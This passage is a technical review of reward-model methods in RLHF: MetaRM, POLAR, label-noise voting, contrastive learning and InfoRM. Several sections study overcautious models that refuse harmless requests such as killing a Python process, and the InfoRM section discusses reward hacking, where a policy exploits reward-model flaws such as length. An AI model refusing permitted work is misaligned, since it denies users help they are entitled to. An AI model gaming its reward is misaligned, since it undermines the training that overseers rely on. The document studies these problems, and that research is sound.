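The reply to this objection is that the final update uses only the preference loss, so human choices constrain how the model ranks responses. Dou and colleagues found that MetaRM predicts held-out human choices about as well as an ordinary reward model does, but those choices come from the original dataset. On responses from the changed policy, the team measured only the spread of reward scores, which increased, and did not test whether the reward model ranked the responses correctly.

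There is also a problem with the team's claim that the trial step makes the reward model learn more from labelled pairs that help to separate the new responses. A labelled pair's influence on the update is proportional to $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The trial step tends to widen the gap for pairs that agree with the spreading, which reduces their influence, and to narrow it for pairs that conflict with the spreading, which increases theirs. For example, the factor is 0.269 at a gap of 1, but falls to 0.182 if the step widens the gap to 1.5 and rises to 0.378 if the step narrows it to 0.5.

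If scores depended linearly on the parameters, a small MetaRM step would widen the score gaps between new responses no more than an ordinary preference step does. A neural network's scores are nonlinear in its parameters, which may be why the measured spread increased anyway.

### What the comparisons show

Dou and colleagues tested the method on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model, using GPT-4 to compare responses to 100 test prompts from each dataset. The table gives the results for the harmlessness part of Anthropic's preference data. PPO is the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, and DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

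| MetaRM round | Opponent | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervised model | 44 | 44 | 12 |
| 2 | Supervised model | 65 | 31 | 4 |
| 3 | Supervised model | 69 | 28 | 3 |
| 4 | Supervised model | 64 | 31 | 5 |
| 3 | Ordinary PPO | 54 | 31 | 15 |
| 3 | DPO | 49 | 16 | 35 |

These results are indirect evidence that the reward model mostly ranks new responses in the right order. If it often ranked them backwards, reinforcement learning would push the policy towards worse responses, and the win rate would be unlikely to rise for three rounds.

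The lead over DPO is less certain. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as wide as 49 to 35, leaving out ties, would occur about 16% of the time. Human judges gave a clearer margin, 53 to 33. The comparison with PPO is uneven because it sets the best of several MetaRM rounds against ordinary PPO. The team does not report results for ordinary PPO over the same number of rounds, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

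The five-point fall in round 4 could be chance, since the test used 100 prompts, but win rates on the helpfulness and summarisation data also fell after peaking, and human judges saw the same pattern. In round 4 on the dialogue data, reward kept rising while perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, fluctuated. Dou and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward may no longer be fully reliable, and they rely on GPT-4 or human judges to decide when to stop.

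They also tested MetaRM on prompts from other datasets, using the policy's unlabelled responses to them for the trial step. In Dou and colleagues' published version, it beats ordinary PPO by 40 wins to 26 losses on harmlessness and 39 to 18 on helpfulness, compared with 54 to 15 and 65 to 5 on the original data. The win rate against PPO therefore falls by 14 points on harmlessness and 26 on helpfulness, which is more than the slight decline Wang and colleagues describe. Still, MetaRM keeps its lead without any new human labels, which is useful where labelling is the main cost.

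### The resemblance between DSRM and MetaRM

DSRM and MetaRM both use a trial step to weight the labelled examples. DSRM takes the step on labelled examples, checks it against a validation set and calculates an explicit weight for each example. MetaRM takes the step on unlabelled responses and weights the labelled examples implicitly, through the point at which it computes the gradient.

The calculations above suggest that DSRM and MetaRM are more alike than the papers imply, since both tend to favour labelled examples that conflict with a second set of data. The papers describe opposite aims, which are finding the weights that do the most harm in DSRM's case and learning more from the pairs that help in MetaRM's.

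Gao, Dou, Yan Liu and Qi Zhang are authors of both papers, but none of the three versions of MetaRM cites DSRM, so the resemblance is not evidence that one method grew out of the other. Meta-learning was already a common technique, and others have applied it to the same problem. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (2024) uses it to train a general reward model for unfamiliar distributions. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small meta-learner to coordinate the generation of new preference data with training as the policy changes.

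DSRM's worst-case objective has a closer parallel in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment Under Distribution Shifts*, by Zhu and colleagues (2025). They use classifiers to estimate how well each training example matches people's actual preferences, then minimise the worst-case loss over the most relevant parts of the data.

### POLAR: learning to tell policies apart

DSRM and MetaRM approach generalisation by keeping the labelled data fixed and changing how much each example counts. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces POLAR, which first trains the reward model on a very large body of text from many language models, without human labels, and later gives it a reference answer to compare with each response. Gao, by then at Shanghai AI Laboratory, is eleventh of the paper's 22 authors.

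The idea starts from a known result about RLHF. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi^*$ the best policy under a given reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$, then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

A reward therefore encodes how the best policy differs from the starting one. Dou and colleagues infer that a reward model should learn to tell policies apart. The formula motivates their method, POLAR, but does not imply it, because the formula compares the probabilities of one response under two policies, while POLAR compares two responses.

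In pre-training, one language model continues a piece of text twice, giving $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a different model continues it once, giving $b$. The reward model sees $a_1$ as the reference and learns to score $a_2$ above $b$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2) - r(x,a_1,b)\big)\big]$$

This is the usual preference loss, except that shared authorship, not a person's choice, determines which text is preferred. The text comes from 184 models, including 78 checkpoints from a single model's training. People then rank three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. The top-ranked response becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second above the third.

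The seven-billion-parameter version of POLAR predicted human preferences on science and mathematics questions with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 54.8% for the best competing model. Reinforcement learning with POLAR raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3. The best competing reward model, which was ten times larger, raised it to 49.6.

An ablation with another policy, InternLM3-8B, separates the sources of the gain. An ordinary reward model trained on the same human rankings raised the policy's score from 56.5 to 59.7. Adding reference answers raised it to 60.8, and then adding pre-training raised it to 63.2. Pre-training therefore accounts for about 70% of POLAR's advantage over the ordinary reward model. Training the policy directly to imitate the reference answers gave 56.4, so the references alone do not explain the result.

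Dou and colleagues say that POLAR generalises robustly out of distribution, but their evidence is its performance across many kinds of task. They do not compare its performance on familiar data and deliberately shifted data, or measure whether the reward model stays accurate as the policy changes, which is the problem MetaRM was designed to solve. Most prompts for human ranking and reinforcement learning came from the same public datasets, though no prompt was used for both.

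POLAR's scores also depend heavily on wording. In one example, the reference gives the correct number of r's in "strawberry" in one short sentence. An identical response scores 0.69, a correct response that counts the letters first scores −6.48, and a wrong response in the reference's wording scores −9.52. Both correct responses rank above the wrong one, but the change of form lowers the correct response's score by 7.2 points, more than twice the 3.0 points that then separate it from the wrong one.

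Pre-training the larger model took 912 GPUs about 175 hours. The team argues that POLAR needs fewer labels in return, listing some 40 million labelled samples for the rival Skywork-Reward-8B. But elsewhere in the paper, the team reports that Skywork-Reward-8B trained on 80,000 preference pairs, fewer than POLAR's 150,000 ranked examples. POLAR also needs a reference answer for every prompt in reinforcement learning. The team generated 1.25 million of these with models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the policy learns to answer as those models do, and the only human judgement comes from the earlier rankings.

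## Surface cues in preference data and refusals

A reward model can go wrong even when its inputs do not shift, because the human comparisons it is trained on contain errors and patterns that are easy to learn. Wang and colleagues examine this problem in the first half of *Secrets of RLHF* Part II, before turning to MetaRM.

### Ten reward models vote on each comparison

People often disagree about which response is better. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another on about 73%. To find doubtful labels in Anthropic's data, Wang's team trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. For each pair, they averaged the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores across the ten models, and called this average the *preference strength*.

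In one pair, a user asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response is a refusal, the rejected one gives an address, and the strength is 9.16. In another pair, a user wants a running plan, both responses contain a follow-up question, and the strength is only 0.003. About a quarter of the training pairs have a negative strength, which means that the ten models on average score the rejected response higher, even though they were trained on the human's label.

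The team then had GPT-4 label the validation pairs and sorted them by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4's labels matched the human labels for 95.6% of the strongest group, 54.4% of a group near zero and 16.4% of the weakest. They also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. The models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the two weakest tenths made those pairs useful for training.

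The vote resembles the bias-only model of the earlier debiasing methods, but its results are used in the opposite way. Reweighting gives more weight to examples whose labels are unlikely under the weak model, whereas Wang's team treats those labels as probable mistakes and reverses or softens them. On MNLI, a similar vote might mark as wrong the labels of the 261 pairs that have full word overlap but no entailment. Reversing all of those labels would make overlap a perfect predictor of entailment in all 2,419 pairs. Using ten models does not prevent this, because they are trained on the same comparisons and can rely on the same shortcut.

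GPT-4's labels partly answer this worry, since they suggest that most labels in the weakest group are wrong. But GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 82 of those 500 pairs, and it may favor some of the same surface features as the reward models. When trained on the full data, the ordinary reward model scored higher on the original validation labels than the models trained with corrected labels. Wang and colleagues attributed this to overfitting to noise, and found that the corrected models performed more consistently across three versions of the validation labels. GPT-4 also rated policies trained with the corrected reward models clearly better on harmful prompts and somewhat better on ordinary ones.

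### What the strongest preferences teach

In the finding closest to dataset bias, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences. These pairs have the most reliable labels, but they did not produce the best reward model. The training loss fell quickly to zero while the validation loss rose, and the researchers conclude that the model learned surface patterns.

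In the home-address pair, for example, the chosen response begins with "No" and the rejected one with "Yes", so a model could separate them without considering what the user asked for. However, the team did not identify a specific pattern, and a model that memorised its training pairs could produce similar loss curves. A test like HANS, with comparisons in which the suspected pattern favours the worse response, would distinguish reliance on that pattern from memorisation.

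Soft labels reduced the problem. They replace full confidence in the human's choice with a probability of $1-\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(g) - \alpha\log\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The usual loss keeps falling as this gap widens. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, where it equals 0.33, and rises to 0.51 at a gap of 5. Pushing an easy pair further apart than 2.2 therefore no longer lowers the loss. Utama and colleagues' confidence regularisation works in much the same way.

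A second change, the adaptive margin, has the opposite effect. It subtracts the preference strength from the gap before computing the loss, so the home-address pair needs a gap of 9.16 to bring its loss down to 0.69. On the strongest tenth of pairs, the margin helped only slightly alone but worked well with soft labels. Yet none of the four recipes that the team tested on the full data softens the labels of the strongest pairs, so this remedy for surface patterns remained a side experiment. Three of the recipes apply the margin to every pair, and the only one with soft labels uses them where the strength is negative.

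### Contrastive learning

Wang and colleagues also found that a reward model's embeddings of chosen and rejected responses overlap heavily. They tried to reduce this with *contrastive learning*, which trains a model to give similar inputs similar embeddings and different inputs different ones. Their most successful version borrows a loss from SimCSE, a method for sentence embeddings. The model processes each response twice with *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of its units, and so produces two slightly different embeddings, $h_i$ and $h_i'$. The loss is

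$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_i')/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_j')/\tau}},$$

where sim is cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant and the sum runs over the batch. Training adds this to the preference loss. It pulls the two copies of a response together and pushes them away from all the other responses.

This loss does not use the human labels. It separates two good responses just as it separates a good one from a bad one, and it can separate them by length as well as by accuracy. Only the preference loss can sort responses into better and worse. Pushing all embeddings apart also tends to spread them more evenly, which makes this loss the part of the RLHF work most like whitening.

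Chosen and rejected responses overlapped less in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, and reinforcement learning became more stable, but the resulting policies were only slightly better than those trained with an ordinary reward model. The team did not test whether the reward model relied less on surface patterns.

### Refusing to kill a Python process

Developers train chatbots to decline dangerous requests, but some models also decline to answer "How can I kill a Python process?", a routine question about stopping a program. In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute such refusals to what they too call shortcuts. They cite the general literature on shortcut learning and an earlier Fudan paper on recognising names in text.

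To measure the problem, they collected over a thousand sensitive words, had GPT-4 write harmless questions containing them, and checked the questions by hand. The resulting test, OKTest, has 300 questions. Seven models refused 31.6% of them on average, with rates ranging from 7.3% for Mistral-7B to 57.0% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The figure in the paper's introduction, over 60% for all seven models, contradicts these results. Most of the models ran with a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) that stressed safety. In a second comparison with eight models, removing that prompt cut the average refusal rate from about 28% to 14%.

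Another experiment is closer in design to the early challenge sets. The team started with commonsense questions that none of the seven models refused. For each question, they defined a placeholder that stood for one of its words but was named after a harmful word, such as "unethical", and then swapped it in. The meaning stayed the same, but the average refusal rate rose from 0 to 76%. GPT-4 refused only 14%. But the altered questions look strange, and a model might refuse them because they resemble attempts to disguise a harmful request.

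Shi and colleagues then looked for the cause inside two models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. They asked each model to classify sentences as safe or unsafe, and estimated a word's influence on the answer by multiplying the attention the word received by the gradient of the loss. "Kill" had about the same influence in harmless sentences as in dangerous ones, and a safety instruction increased this influence. The team concludes that the models judge safety by the harmful word and neglect its context.

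The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. The score measures the size of a word's influence but not its direction, and even a model that understood both sentences would need to read "kill" in each. Showing that the model neglects the context would also require measuring the influence of "Python process". The placeholder experiment is better evidence of a shortcut because it shows how the model responds when the cue is changed.

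The team's remedy adjusts the model's output probabilities during generation and requires no retraining. It lowered refusals on OKTest to about 7% with little measured loss of safety. The team could not determine where the shortcut came from because the developers had not released all of their training data. They suggest two possible causes, biased human feedback and shortcuts in reward models, but tested neither.

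### Linear Alignment

Linear Alignment, a method from ICML 2024 with Gao as first author, does without a trained reward model. At each step of a response, the language model computes its scores for the next word twice, once with a written principle in the prompt and once without. The method treats the difference as the direction in which a reward would push the model, and takes one step that way:

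$$\mu^* = \mu + \lambda\,\frac{\mu_p - \mu}{\lVert \mu_p - \mu\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu_p$ are the scores without and with the principle, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. The method requires no training. With GPT-4 as the judge, it beat PPO by 36 wins to 26 losses per hundred comparisons on Vicuna, and by 27 to 25 on Mistral. On 536 multiple-choice questions about individual users' preferences, it raised Mistral's accuracy from 66.1% to 77.2%. *Amulet* (2025), a later method for adapting to such preferences, cites Linear Alignment. Gao's team discusses generalisation across model sizes and kinds of preference, but does not frame the problem in terms of shortcuts or cite the dataset-bias papers. The documented connection is with the refusal study, which lists Linear Alignment among the work that motivated its remedy. Linear Alignment could itself increase false refusals, because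 it amplifies the effect of a prompt, its general principles include declining risky requests, and safety prompts increase false refusals. Its evaluation does not measure them.

### Later evidence on refusal cues

False refusals persist in newer models. In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a harder test by having GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite prompts to make refusals more likely, while a safety check removed harmful versions. Human annotators judged about 93% of the final prompts to be safe. Without a safety instruction, nine models refused an average of 35% of the 582 prompts, compared with 11% of OKTest. The highest rates were 74% for Claude 3.5 and 65% for Llama 3.1, though the rewriting had targeted Llama 3.1.

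Wu and colleagues also blame shortcut learning, and they support this by changing individual words. Llama 3.1 refused to give a recipe for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor", but complied when "bold" replaced "dangerous" and "burst" replaced "explode". Their few hand-picked examples illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

Their fine-tuning experiment gives more evidence about the cause, which Shi and colleagues left open. Training Llama 3.1 on a safety dataset alone raised its refusals on XSTest, an independent set of harmless prompts, from 11% to 47%. When the team added 3,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers, the rate was 6%. A plausible explanation is that alarming words predicted refusal in the safety data until the new examples broke that link. McCoy and colleagues had used the same kind of remedy when they added HANS-like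 pairs to MNLI. It had a drawback here too, since the model refused 74% of the prompts in one set of attempts to bypass its safety training, down from 81% with the safety data alone, though both rates are well above the original model's 53%.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of single words more systematically, and they place the problem in the line of research that began with biased inference datasets. They took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing a word with little influence changed refusals by at most 2 points. Because the request stays the same, this is stronger evidence of a surface cue than an attention score. However, the check that the synonyms preserved the meaning was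 done by language models, not people.

They also compared the models' internal states after harmful words and matched neutral ones, such as "bomb" and "garden". Different harmful words shifted the state in much the same direction just before the response began. The team then rated 71,583 words along this direction for Qwen3.5-4B. Adding any of the ten highest-rated words to harmless prompts that the model almost never refused raised refusals by 37 points more than adding neutral words did. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so some of the effect may come from misunderstanding what the user wanted.

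The internal measurements conflict with the explanation in the refusal study. In Qwen3.5-4B, attention from the position where the response begins is no greater to a harmful word than to its neutral counterpart. Late processing layers produce 73% of the shift, and direct attention to the word produces only 1%. Zhang and colleagues analysed this mechanism in only one model, which Shi and colleagues did not examine, so both accounts could be right about their own models. The studies agree on the behaviour, but they do not show that it comes from a reward model. Zhang's team also notes that its experiments do not establish whether safety training creates the direction.

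Moving the model's internal state slightly back along this direction resembles feature-based debiasing methods such as LEACE. This shift lowered refusals on a benchmark of harmless prompts by only 2.9 percentage points, from 88.6%. Adding counterexamples to the training data has so far worked much better, though the two results come from different models and tests.

### Filtering spurious features out of reward models

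The best-known surface cue in reward models is length. If people tend to choose longer responses, a reward model can learn to reward length itself, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no more helpful. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reviews several remedies, one of which trains a reward model with two outputs to separate length from the other features behind a preference. CausalAPM treats word overlap similarly. Both methods require the designer to name the cue beforehand.

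Miao's team proposes a reward model, InfoRM, that needs no such list. It compresses each response into a representation $S$ that should be informative about the human preference $Y$ but carry as little information as possible about the text $X$:

$$\max\; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S)$$

$I$ is *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, and $\beta$ controls the amount of compression. This approach, called an *information bottleneck*, discards details that do not help predict the preference. The methods in the 2022 Fudan papers remove correlations between features for the same purpose.

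InfoRM has a similar weakness, because a spurious feature helps predict the label in the training data. In the earlier example with two features, the bottleneck can drop the surface feature $s$ if the core feature $c$ always equals the label, because $s$ then adds no information about the label. But if the model detects only the imperfect $\tilde{c}$, which is right 90% of the time, $s$ is exactly as informative as $\tilde{c}$ and the objective favors neither. Length could similarly remain after compression, since it takes little information to represent and often predicts what people choose.

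Miao and colleagues report that InfoRM consistently produced better policies than a standard reward model. They also noticed that responses produced by reward hacking lay far from the supervised model's responses in the compressed representation. They measure this with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is the ordinary distance after whitening:

$$d(z)^2 = (z-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-m) = \big\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}(z-m)\big\rVert^2$$

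Here $z$ represents the new response, and $m$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance for the supervised model's responses. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.8. A response one unit above average on both has a squared distance of about 1.1. A response one unit above average on the first and one unit below on the second has a squared distance of 10, because the two features usually rise and fall together.

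During reinforcement learning, a penalty on this distance discourages the policy from producing such outliers. The method uses whitening to detect unusual responses, whereas Gao's team used it to change what a classifier learns. The penalty should catch a policy that departs sharply from normal responses, but a modest increase in length, in a direction where supervised responses already vary widely, would barely increase it.
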